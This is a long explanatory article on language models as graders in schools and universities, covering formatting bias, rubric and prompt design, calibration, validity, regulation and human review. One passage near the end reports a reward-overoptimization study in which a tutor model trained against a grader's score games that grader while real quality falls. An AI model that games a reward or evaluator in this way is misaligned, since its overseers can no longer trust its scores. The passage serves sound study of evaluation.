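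*EduFair-Bench* suggests that the grader responded to the question mark and the familiar wording. This rubric didn't cause that, because it required neither feature, unlike the clarity rubric, which required numbered steps for a high score. But the prompt included an instruction for deciding doubtful cases when checking whether the tutor gave away an answer, and no matching instruction for scaffolding. The missing instruction may have made the grader more lenient. The example is one conversation, chosen to show how people and the model differed.

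Measuring learning takes time and requires real students, so some researchers use a language model to play the student. *ParaStudent* (2025) compared simulated students with real ones who were revising computer code after feedback. Models that were only told to act as students fixed their code too successfully, without the gradual trial and error of real novices. A model trained to act as a student better imitated how students misapply advice. If a simulated student can use almost any feedback, a vague hint and a well-judged one may produce the same improvement. Ratings that were correctly higher for the better hint would then seem unrelated to learning.

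## Can better rubrics and prompts turn a model grader towards substance?

The simplest remedy is to tell a grader what doesn't count. Neagu and colleagues warn their scaffolding judge against counting length, fluency and formatting. They also define each score by how much of the thinking a reply leaves to the student, so neat formatting alone doesn't raise the score.

| Score | What the tutor's reply does |
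|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the answer or the next result and asks nothing |
| 2 | Explains at length with the answer included, then adds a token question |
| 3 | Gives part of the answer away, or asks a question so leading that the answer is obvious |
| 4 | Withholds the answer and asks about the step the student is on |
| 5 | Asks one short question aimed exactly at the student's error and leaves the whole step to the student |

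The judge nearly always agreed with people about which of two replies was better scaffolding. This doesn't show that the warning works, because Neagu and colleagues never ran the judge without it. The pairs also came from one of the four benchmarks they used to write the rubric, so the labels and the rubric probably reflect a similar idea of good scaffolding. If the poor replies mostly gave the answer away, a judge could have recognized them by that alone. A harder test would use pairs where the worse reply had the numbered steps and run the judge with and without the warning.

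The score levels also penalize some good replies. A tutor who confirms a student's correct answer by repeating it gets a low score for revealing the answer. Neagu and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

### Asking what each step depends on

Suppose a rubric for written explanations includes the criterion "The explanation provides clear scaffolding (1 to 5)". A grader could reasonably take that to mean clearly marked steps. A version for the fraction example could focus on dependencies instead:

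> The reader knows that 6 ÷ 2 can mean "how many twos fit in 6" but has never divided by a fraction. The explanation should help them understand why dividing by 1/2 doubles a number.
>
> 1. Quote the first sentence that states or uses each of these ideas: the meaning of the division, two halves in each whole, doubling, and the invert-and-multiply rule.
> 2. For each idea, name the other ideas the reader needs to understand it.
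> 3. List every idea that comes before one it depends on.
> 4. Score 5 if the list is empty, 1 if it includes the rule, and 3 otherwise.
>
> Ignore step numbers, headings and words such as "first" and "next".

Version A should get a 1 because the rule comes too early, and Version B should get a 5. Adding numbers to Version B or removing them from Version A shouldn't change either score.

The quotations let a teacher check the grader's work. If the grader missed that turning 1/2 upside down in Step 2 is already the rule, the teacher would see that it had quoted the wrong sentence. Ordinary software could calculate the score from the list, in case the grader made a correct list and then ignored it. A separate criterion could cover whether the layout helps readers keep their place, so that useful numbering still earned credit without hiding a bad order.

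This criterion is untested, and it takes more work than the vague one because somebody has to decide, for every topic, who the reader is and which ideas matter. A grader could also get the dependencies wrong, so a teacher might do better to supply them than to leave the second step to the model.

### How much a detailed rubric helps

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding a detailed rubric to the prompt. Three instructors independently marked 1,200 answers in which second-year computer engineering students wrote Linux commands. Four models then marked the same answers with two prompts. The basic prompt included the question, course materials and the maximum mark. The fuller one added the instructors' rubric, with alternative solutions and deductions for common mistakes.

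The study measured agreement with an intraclass correlation. In the version used for the models, a score of 1 means that a model ranks and spaces the answers exactly as the instructors do, even if all its marks are higher or lower by the same amount. The four models scored between 0.78 and 0.83 without the rubric and between 0.84 and 0.89 with it. The instructors' agreement with one another was 0.95 on a slightly stricter version of the measure. It isn't certain that the rubric alone produced the models' gain. According to the paper's text, only the prompt with the rubric supplied the correct answer, though the printed basic prompt also has a place for it.

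The next table averages the four models' figures by type of question, from least to most demanding.

| Type of question | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Simple changes, such as copying files | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Combining commands or setting permissions | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Advanced system management | 0.84 | 0.86 |

In Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues' study, average agreement between the models and the instructors with the rubric was highest on the easiest questions and hardly differed among the other three types. Without the rubric, agreement was as high on the hardest questions as on the easiest. The paper concludes that agreement falls steadily as questions become more demanding, but these averages don't show a steady decline. GPT 5.2 was the only model that, with the rubric, agreed least with the instructors on the hardest questions,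 and its agreement on those questions was 0.82 with or without the rubric. The study doesn't report how well the instructors agreed with each other on each type of question, so some of the variation may come from disagreement among them.

Some mistakes came from marking each answer in isolation. A student might create a file under an unexpected name in one question and then correctly use that name in the next. The AI graders marked the later answer wrong because the name didn't match the model solution, but the instructors could tell what the student was doing. A better rubric for the second question wouldn't fully solve this, because the evidence is in the first answer.

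A more detailed rubric can also make a grader worse. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, gave five open models either a full rubric or just the names of the qualities to score. When the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave each essay a single overall score, the full rubric raised weighted kappa from 0.53 to 0.60. When the model scored six qualities at once, the full rubric lowered average kappa from 0.32 to 0.24. For cohesion, the quality closest to the order of ideas, kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.41.

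Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several qualities interfere with one another. The models they tested are older than today's leading graders, which may handle long rubrics better. Still, it seems sensible to grade a demanding criterion, such as the order of ideas, in a separate request. Separate requests also reduced the halo effect in the study of Brazilian exam essays.

### Marking from the syllabus

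A detailed rubric can still misstate what the exam requires. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, tried to prevent this by building a grader around official documents for the school-leaving exams in New South Wales, Australia. For each question, the system finds the relevant parts of the syllabus and looks up command words such as "explain" in the state's glossary. It then follows the state's marking principles to write criteria for that question before marking any answers.

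The researchers compared the system's marks with one tutor's on 37 questions. They also tried a simpler method, giving GPT-5 the syllabus, the command words and five marked examples, then asking it to mark each answer directly. This method agreed with the tutor more closely than the system did, with a weighted kappa of 0.64. The tutor had worked under time pressure and made some errors, so closer agreement doesn't prove that the simpler method marked better.

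The syllabus-based system did better on written reasons for the marks. Two other language models compared its reasons with the tutor's, and on average they preferred the system's on 26 questions and rated the two equally on 11. However, the judging criteria came from the same marking principles the system was designed to follow, which gave it an advantage.

Two disagreements between the system and the tutor show what precise criteria can and can't do. In one, a student misspelled much of an answer about the effects of transnational corporations on developing countries. The tutor called it incomprehensible and gave it 0 out of 4. The system looked past the misspellings, worked out that the student meant tax avoidance and environmental damage, and gave it 1.

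The other question asked students to discuss the consequences of a worsening current account deficit. The tutor gave one answer full marks and called it a model response, but the system gave it 1 out of 4 because it covered only the negative consequences. The official glossary allows students to give points for and/or against, but the researchers had set the system to require both. A consistent grader will apply a mistaken criterion to every student, so teachers need to check the criteria as well as the marks.

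Studitory, an online study platform, now uses the system. Between 31 January and 7 March 2026 it processed 3,166 answers, and people overrode 92 of the marks (2.9%). The low override rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because users may have left marks they disagreed with unchanged. Nobody had recorded a reason for an override or filled in the feedback ratings.

### Learning from teachers' past marking

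Teachers also apply rules that aren't in any official document. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TeachGrade*, try to recover these rules from 20 marked answers for each type of exam task. A language model compares answers that earned more and less credit, then writes down the rules the teachers seem to have followed. One rule from a politics exam is to give about half the credit when a student states the right principle but doesn't apply it sufficiently to the source material.

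The system also stores the individual steps of the 20 answers with the teachers' marks. When it marks a new answer, a first pass estimates how complete each step is and finds stored steps with similar content and completeness. A second pass then marks the whole answer using the rules and the stored steps, without seeing the first pass's scores.

Yan and colleagues tested this on 3,829 answers across 12 tasks, in subjects from physics to history. Average weighted kappa rose from 0.75 with direct marking by the same model to 0.85. The share of steps given exactly the teacher's mark rose from 54.9% to 62.7%.

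Almost half of the gain in kappa came from one task, fill-in-the-blank mathematics, where direct marking scored only 0.37, compared with 0.89 for the full system. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.88 on that task without any help, and its average gain across all 12 tasks was only 0.04. The 20 examples and the test could also include different students' answers to the same question, so the system might do less well on new questions.

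Yan and colleagues ran further tests on four of the tasks to see which information mattered.

| What the grader had | Average weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Five marked answers in the prompt | 0.73 |
| Five marked answers chosen for similarity to the new one | 0.76 |
| The full system, without teachers' marks for each step | 0.75 |
| The full system, without the question's rubric | 0.78 |
| The full system | 0.80 |

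Hiding the teachers' marks for individual steps did more harm than removing the rubric. The first two methods used one model call per answer instead of two, which may account for some of their disadvantage.

Marks for each step can also reveal errors that a total hides. In one mathematics answer, the grader's first pass gave a point too many for differentiating a function and a point too few for a later conclusion. The errors cancelled out, so the total matched the teacher's mark of 4 out of 12. The grader corrected both errors in the second pass. Across the whole test, the second pass corrected 344 wrong totals but made 218 correct ones wrong.

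A similar system could in principle learn how teachers judge the order of ideas. Teachers would need to mark explanations idea by idea and note where something came too early, because a single score for each explanation wouldn't show what they had noticed. But if the teachers gave extra marks for neat numbering, the system would probably learn to do that too.

### No single best prompt

In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues found little reason to expect that a prompt that has worked elsewhere will work for a university that copies it. The study is from the same project as the comparison of machine and human marks at three UK universities, and uses 153 psychology assignments set aside for choosing prompts.

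The researchers varied three parts of the prompt, with three options for each:

- **Criteria:** none, a summary of each grade, or the full rubric.
- **Information about marks:** none, the usual spread of marks, or the spread plus a warning that models tend to give middling marks.
- **Method:** mark directly, judge substance, evidence and clarity separately before giving a mark, or choose a grade band and weigh the evidence for and against it.

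GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each graded every assignment with each of the 27 resulting prompts. The table gives the root mean square error, a typical distance from the human mark that counts large errors more heavily. The last column shows the error from giving every assignment that university's average mark.

| University | Best model and prompt | Worst model and prompt | Average mark for everyone |
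|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 7.0 |

At all three universities, the worst combination was less accurate than grading without reading the assignments. The real gap between best and worst is probably smaller than the measured gap, because Corsi and colleagues picked the best and worst of 81 combinations using only about 50 assignments per university.

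The part of the prompt that mattered most depended on the model. The criteria accounted for 57% of the variation in error between Gemini's prompts, but had no significant effect for the other two models. The method accounted for 35% of the variation for GPT and 32% for Claude, and information about marks accounted for another 24% for Claude. With only 27 prompts per model, these percentages are very uncertain.

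At the third university, the best prompt told Gemini how marks were usually spread and warned it about giving middling marks, but contained no marking criteria. Information like this can bring a grader's marks closer to people's without making it better at judging an argument. Telling a grader to consider substance does not guarantee better marking either. The worst combination there had Claude judge substance, evidence and clarity separately, but gave it neither criteria nor information about marks.

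None of these results shows whether a prompt made a model less responsive to visible structure, because the researchers varied the prompts but not the form of the assignments.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders do better when they reason first. They had three small Qwen 3 models choose the better of two chatbot answers on a general benchmark, with reasoning switched on and off. The percentages of correct choices for the largest model are below.

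| Method | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Direct verdict with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Several direct verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| Reasoning first | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Reasoning helped most on difficult chat and reasoning tasks. A rubric worked better for safety, possibly because the judge had to apply a specific policy. Judging whether an explanation puts ideas in a sound order requires a definition of sound order and careful checking, so a grader may need both a rubric and time to reason.

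Jayarao and colleagues also had another model pad the worse answer in each pair. The judge kept its original verdict 73.9% of the time without reasoning and 83.5% of the time with it. On difficult chat tasks, padding still changed 28% of the reasoning judge's verdicts. An unchanged verdict can also be wrong, and making an answer longer isn't the same as adding headings or numbered steps. The models were small and the tasks weren't educational, so the gains from reasoning may not carry over to the models that schools use, many of which already reason before answering.

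Even if a grader already understands fractions, reasoning won't necessarily lead it to consider the order of ideas. Removing the formatting first, as researchers did in the study of workplace briefs, stops a grader from rewarding headings but doesn't help it notice when ideas are poorly ordered.

### Correcting and averaging the scores

Other remedies adjust the grader's scores without changing the grader. In Kucia and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale, so a school could add a point to each grammar score. To find this offset, teachers would score a small sample and calculate the average difference between their scores and the model's. Kucia and colleagues recommend this approach but didn't test how accurate the corrected scores would be.

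They calculated how many human-scored essays it takes to detect an offset. In the set with six qualities, five were usually enough, partly because they enlarged the sample only until the offset was statistically detectable, which makes small numbers more likely. Measuring an offset takes more data than detecting one. If a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, five essays give the average error to within about 0.9 points either way, and 50 give it to within 0.2.

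Shifting all of a model's scores by the same amount can make its average match the teachers' without improving any comparison between explanations. In the invented scores from the two-by-two test, for example, the model's average is one point above the teachers', so subtracting one point from each of its scores would make the averages match.

| Version | Teachers | Model | Model minus one point |
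|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered, sound order | 8.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Plain, sound order (Version B) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Numbered, broken order (Version A) | 5.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Plain, broken order | 4.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The two averages now match at 6.25, but the model still scores Version A above Version B, and Version B's score is further from the teachers' than it was before the correction. Widening the gaps between the model's scores wouldn't help either. Tripling them would make the model's order effect as large as the teachers', but would also raise its form effect from 1.5 points to 4.5, compared with the teachers' 0.5.

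A similar pattern appears in real essays by students learning English. When Llama scored the essays' content with the full rubric, its average error was only 0.02 points, which left little average error to correct, but its weighted kappa with the human scores was only 0.41.

A panel averages several judgments, from the same model or from different ones. This works well against random error, but if every judgment includes an extra 1.5 points for numbered steps, the average will too.

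Judgments from the same model, or from models with similar training, are rarely independent. The three models in the UK university study usually erred in the same direction, so averaging their judgments helped only a little. For the judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested, combining repeated verdicts raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point and used three times the computation. Having it reason before giving a verdict raised accuracy by more than ten points and used about twice the computation.

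Neither an offset nor a panel can supply information that the original scores don't contain. Suppose a grader gives a 7 to both Version B and a plain paragraph that starts with the rule. Any correction based only on those scores will treat the two texts alike, and so will a panel of graders that all make the same mistake. A more varied panel of five might include one grader that noticed the order. But if that grader took off 3 points and the other four took off none, the average would fall by only 0.6. Averaging would be more useful if all five graders checked the order as a separate criterion.

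## What should schools and universities let model graders decide?

Whether a model grader is good enough depends on what a school wants to do with its scores. A grader that gives a little too much credit for headings may do no harm when it comments on practice essays, but if it decides exam results, someone could lose a university place because of the same bias.

### Validity depends on the use

In the 1980s Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued that people must justify the conclusions they draw from a test score and what they do as a result, because no test is valid or invalid in itself. He described two main ways a score can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the score misses part of what it is supposed to measure, as when a grader scores scaffolding without checking the order of ideas. In construct-irrelevant variance, the score changes with something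 irrelevant, such as headings that don't help the reader.

Michael Kane, another measurement researcher, proposed a way to put this into practice. Anyone who uses a score should write out the chain of claims that leads from it to a decision, then test the least certain ones. For an exam question on dividing fractions, the chain might be:

1. The marker applied the rubric correctly.
2. The student would get a similar mark on a similar question, or from another marker.
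3. The mark reflects how well the student understands division by fractions outside the exam.
4. Using the mark to award a qualification does more good than harm.

Agreement with human markers mainly supports the first two claims. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, points out that agreement alone shows only that a grader can predict human marks. It may predict them from features unrelated to the exam's purpose.

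### From lesson plans to exam marks

There is little evidence that a lesson scored higher by a model will teach a class better, which is what matters most when a teacher has a model choose one of twenty fraction lessons. The models that rated mathematics lessons in Hardy and Kim's study didn't identify the teachers whose students gained most. A poor choice may do little harm, because the teacher reads the lesson before using it and can see that a rule comes before its reason. But the teacher can't make this check on every lesson if the grader cuts 500 to five, and never sees the plain-prose lesson it ranked fortieth. It would be safer to have the grader flag factual errors and let the teacher choose.

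A school comparing two AI tutors needs accurate averages, not accurate scores for each conversation. Averaging over 1,000 conversations removes most of the grader's random error but doesn't reduce a bias towards numbered replies, so a large sample can make a biased comparison look precise. The grader could reasonably narrow a long list of tutors to two or three, but the school should then compare those by what students can do without help after using them.

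Mistakes matter less in practice feedback, because a student can ignore a bad comment or ask a teacher about it, and the score has no permanent consequences. In two 2024 studies that Joanna Williamson cites, Kortemeyer and Henkel et al. judged language models useful for feedback or low-stakes tests, and models have improved since. But students learn from feedback what good work looks like, so over time a grader that keeps praising signposts may teach them to write signposts. Teachers who stop reading practice work also lose one of their main ways of finding out what students have misunderstood. A sensible compromise is for the model to comment on every draft and the teacher to read a few from each class.

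Marks that count need evidence for the whole chain, and students need a reason for the mark and a way to challenge it. Joanna Williamson concludes that there is no general case yet for AI marking in high-stakes exams, so exam boards need evidence for each qualification. Gathering it takes a lot of work in England, because exam boards rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand. People first have to mark a sample of answers to check a grader on a new question, which uses up some of the time the grader saves.

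### How the weights pick the winner

Suppose a grader scores two lessons out of 5 for substance and for structure, and a school combines the scores.

| | Substance | Structure | Equal weights | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson A | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Lesson B | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Lesson A wins with equal weights, and Lesson B wins when substance gets 90% of the weight. If the weight on substance is w, the totals are:

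Lesson A = 3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 2w

Lesson B = 4w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 2w

The two lessons score the same when w is 0.75, so Lesson A scores higher whenever substance counts for less than three-quarters of the total. A school that asks for one overall score leaves the weighting to the grader and can't see what weights it used. Separate scores at least let the school choose the weights itself.

Even then, the stated weights can mislead. If the grader gives every lesson between 3.9 and 4.1 for substance but anything from 1 to 5 for structure, then under the 0.9 and 0.1 weights, two lessons' total scores can differ by at most 0.18 points because of substance but by up to 0.4 because of structure. The model judge in Wang and colleagues' study of lesson activities gave almost everything full marks for scaffolding, so this could easily happen.

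Instead of adding the scores, a school could reject every lesson that scores below 4 for substance and use structure only to choose among the rest. This rule would exclude Lesson A, however tidy it was, but it depends on the substance score being accurate. If a halo effect from the neat layout raised Lesson A's substance score from 3 to 4, the lesson would pass.

### Writing for the grader

Authors who know how a grader scores will change their lessons. In a few minutes, Lesson B's author could add headings and numbering, raising the structure score from 2 to 5 and, with equal weights, the total from 3.0 to 4.5. Lesson A's author would have to improve the explanation itself to catch up.

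This may not be a bad result. If every author did the same, all the lessons would get a 5 for structure and the ranking would depend on substance again. Authors would lose out if they didn't know about the grader or if their lessons worked better as plain prose. But formatting can also change the teaching. An author who turns an explanation into steps may put the rule in Step 1 because it makes a good first step, and leave the reason until the end, which would raise the lesson's score but make it less effective.

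AI tutors can adapt to a grader much further than human authors can. A developer can use the grader's score as the reward in training, so that the tutor produces many thousands of replies and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this process by using one reward model in place of human judgment and training smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimized a chatbot against a smaller model, its scores from that model kept rising, while its scores from the first model rose and then fell. An evaluation that used the same grader as training would show only the rise. A school should therefore ask vendors which graders they trained against and use a different grader, or people, for its own comparison.

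Students adapt too. Suppose a grader responds only to structure. In its first year, its marks correlate at 0.8 with knowledge, because students who know more also organize their answers better. Teachers then notice what scores well and hand out a template. Now nearly everyone's answers are tidy, and the correlation drops to 0.3 even though the grader hasn't changed. Researchers call the effect of an assessment on teaching and learning "washback".

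In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer thought students were very likely to change how they write once they knew a machine would mark their work, so a trial on essays written for human readers could give misleading results. Joanna Williamson suggests that students might, for example, learn to write in a particularly bland or flowery style.

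Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), are more optimistic. They run No More Marking, a company that sells writing assessments in which judges, now mostly AI, repeatedly choose the better of two pupils' pieces. Christodoulou reviews the best, worst and most disputed essays after each assessment, and has tried to think of ways to get an undeserved top mark but hasn't found one. However, her search was informal, she has a commercial interest in the result, and the company hasn't yet run the deliberate attacks it is considering. The company also says it still needs to examine washback.

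### Checks before use

Williamson, Xi and Breyer's framework contains the best-known numerical standards for automated scoring. These standards use quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa in which a disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

| What to compare | Limit |
|---|---|
| Machine and human marks (weighted kappa and correlation) | At least 0.70 |
| Machine–human agreement and agreement between two people | A drop of no more than 0.10 |
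| Average machine mark and average human mark | No more than 0.15 standard deviations apart |
| The same averages within any group of students | No more than 0.10 standard deviations apart |

A correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half the variation in human marks (0.7² = 0.49). If marks have a standard deviation of 10, the limits on the averages are 1.5 marks overall and 1 mark within a group. A grader has to pass every test, so if two people agree with a kappa of 0.90, a grader with a kappa of 0.75 fails because it falls too far short of the human figure, even though it meets the basic standard. None of the models that Mathew and colleagues tried on American school essays would have come close to passing.

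In a 2023 memorandum, ETS researchers still describe weighted kappa, the drop from human agreement and the difference in averages as the most widely used statistics. However, the limits were for machine marks used alongside human ones, and Williamson, Xi and Breyer suggested stricter limits for a machine that marks alone. ETS has also written broader guidance, beginning with *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), which covers both human and machine scoring. Joanna Williamson explains that the ETS guidelines set no universal pass mark. Instead, ETS expects test designers to justify a threshold for each assessment, considering what the scores are for and what harm they might do.

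A long exam may need a stricter limit on scoring error than a short one. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* warns that the usual thresholds may allow too much error as the number of written questions grows. Random errors partly cancel over ten questions, but an extra half mark for neat layout on every question adds up to five marks.

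High overall agreement can hide a serious fault in how an AI judges a small share of the work. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that two people choose the same piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, and that their AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. They take this as a sign that people and AI value broadly the same things, and they may be right. But suppose the weaker piece is much better organized in 5% of pairs, and the AI agrees with people on only 35% of those pairs and on 85% of the rest. Its overall agreement would still be 82.5% (0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 35). There is no evidence that No More Marking's judges behave like this, but the overall figure can't rule it out. The company could check by sorting the disagreements by features of the writing.

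A school should calculate agreement between model and human marks separately for each criterion, including the order of ideas, and for each group of students, such as those still learning the language of the exam. Feser and Tschisgale's finding that graders underrated science answers written in weak language shows why. Comparing average marks isn't enough, because a grader that pulls all marks towards the middle will seem to favor any group with low marks. As Joanna Williamson describes, Johnson and Zhang (2024) therefore compared machine and human marks both overall and among students of similar ability, as estimated from human marks. They found differences between racial and ethnic groups in GPT-4o's essay scores but couldn't determine which aspects of the essays caused them.

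Small institutions will struggle to do this well. With 50 students, the uncertainty in the average gap between machine and human marks could easily be twice the limit in the table. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many students, so departments may have to pool their results.

Trials with altered texts are cheaper and test more directly whether the grader rewards visible structure. A school could take 40 pieces of past work, prepare each one with and without headings and numbers, and have the grader score both versions. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a five-point scale, the school can estimate the average effect to within about 0.16 points. With lessons, it should also move a rule ahead of its reason and see whether the score falls. The school should decide beforehand how large a formatting effect it will accept, because it may be tempted to excuse a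 small bias once it has paid for the software.

Two people should mark a sample independently, without seeing the machine's mark, so the school knows how closely people agree on the task. The study of three UK universities lacked this comparison.

In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) recommend that the evidence for prompted language models also include a record of how the prompt and model were chosen, and tests of whether scores stay the same over time. Repeated tests matter because a company can update its model without warning, which would make earlier checks out of date. The researchers applied their approach to GPT-4's scores on a writing test and judged the evidence too weak to justify reporting those scores to students unless an older scoring program or human markers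 also contributed.

### What the rules allow

In England, Ofqual's (2024) policy on AI doesn't allow an AI system to be the sole marker of students' work for a regulated qualification, such as a GCSE or A level, partly because Ofqual's regulations require human judgment in marking. Ofqual also considers the risks of bias, inaccuracy and opaque decisions too great for now, but sees a role for AI in supporting human markers and checking their work. Conventional software that follows fixed marking rules set by people doesn't count as AI under the policy.

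The rule extends to coursework that schools mark themselves. A notice from the exam board Gateway Qualifications, *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. Another regulation requires the marker to consider all the admissible evidence in an answer. Joanna Williamson notes that it would be hard to show that a language model had done this, since nobody could tell from a mark alone whether the model had ignored half the answer.

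Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026, with more emphasis on safe innovation. The rule on sole marking appears to stand, as BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* states that the regulatory approach "remains the same". The policy does not stop teachers from using a model to comment on homework or choose a worksheet.

The EU AI Act classes educational AI systems as high-risk if they decide admissions or evaluate learning outcomes, even when the purpose is to guide what a student learns next. This clearly covers exam marking, and it may cover a practice tool that scores answers and then chooses the next lesson. It probably doesn't cover using a grader to compare textbooks or AI tutors, because that doesn't assess any student.

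Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks, document how they work and make human oversight possible. Schools and universities that use them must assign oversight to competent people. Some supporting roles are exempt. The Act's introduction gives the example of software that checks a teacher's past grades and flags any that depart from the teacher's usual pattern.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament (2026) voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists education among the areas affected. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the change is now in force and moves the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

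The United States has no national exam regulator, so states, districts and testing companies largely make their own decisions. In a 2023 report on AI, the federal Department of Education recommended keeping people involved in educational decisions. In a 2025 letter, it said that schools could spend federal grant money on AI and that educators should lead its use. Neither document sets an accuracy standard for machine marking. Texas already combines machine and human scoring in its state tests, and the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR hybrid scoring study* evaluates the results using measures that include exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa.

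Universities mostly set their own policies. At the University of South Australia, academics are the primary markers and AI is a second reader. Times Higher Education reports that Rhodora Abadia, an associate dean at the university, warned that AI may be biased towards conventionally structured arguments, which could hurt students whose answers take another form. In September 2025, Jisc, which provides digital services to UK universities and colleges, began piloting three AI-assisted marking tools that don't replace human markers. HEPI's *Dear DfE… Show Your Workings* (2025), an article from a higher education think tank, supports the pilots because the tools match feedback to a rubric and highlight inconsistencies.

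### Workload, consistency and trust

One practical reason to use model graders is the amount of reading that grading requires. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) imagines an instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words once and writes 200 words of feedback on each. The instructor would read and write 85,000 words for one assignment, nearly the length of George Orwell's *1984*. A model could return comments the same day, while students still remember what they were trying to say.

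Human marking is also uneven. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points to fatigue, inconsistency and standards that drift as a marker works through a pile. The association represents technology providers as well as exam boards, so it has an interest in wider use, but few teachers would deny the problem. Christodoulou and Wheadon found that most of the big disagreements between people and their AI judges came from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. The AI judges also agreed with one another more than people did. But consistency only helps if the standard is right. A single model grader that rewards headings will reward them in every course, whereas the layout preferences of ten different teachers may partly cancel out across a student's courses.

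The e-Assessment Association describes a project that sends answers to a person when the machine's confidence is low. The project's marks matched the agreed benchmark more than 91% of the time. This division of work makes sense if the machine's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but Joanna Williamson warns that with current models it often isn't. A grader that mistakes tidy structure for understanding could give wrong marks with high confidence, and those answers would not be sent to a person.

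Many students dislike the idea of AI marking. Copeland cites studies in South Africa and South Korea in which students distrusted AI grades, and others in which they missed the personal touch in feedback. Copeland's main objection is that students come to university partly for their instructor's expertise, and feedback is one of the few times the instructor applies it to their own work. In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson agrees that students tend to be strongly opposed when surveyed, but thinks the survey questions are too crude. Students might answer differently if they knew whether a person would check the mark, or what else the university would do with the money.

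Many examiners are also practising teachers, and Joanna Williamson worries that if they stop marking, schools will lose the knowledge of assessment they bring back to the classroom. Universities in England and Wales also rely on the principle of academic judgment. By law, the body that reviews student complaints can't overrule an expert's opinion of what a piece of work deserves, but Dickinson points out that it can ask whether an expert formed an opinion at all. If a lecturer approved a model's proposed mark in seconds, the university might struggle to show that the lecturer had formed one.

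People tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, which can weaken the usual safeguard of having a person review every machine mark. Wonkhe describes a randomized experiment in *PNAS Nexus* in which 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Some were told the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. When the mark was too low, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if they thought an AI had given it. When it was too high, the supposed source made no difference. So if an AI grader undermarks good answers written in plain prose or weak English, a reviewing teacher may be less likely to put the marks right than if a colleague had made the same mistake.

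Marking separately avoids this, but it saves no time because the teacher still does all the original work. Joanna Williamson sees more promise in having AI check human marking. In Copeland's example, the instructor could mark all 50 essays first, have the model mark them too, and reread the five on which the two differed most. To avoid being swayed, the instructor should reread them without knowing whether the model's mark was higher or lower. Students might get fairer marks, but the instructor would have to read 7,500 words on top of the original 85,000.
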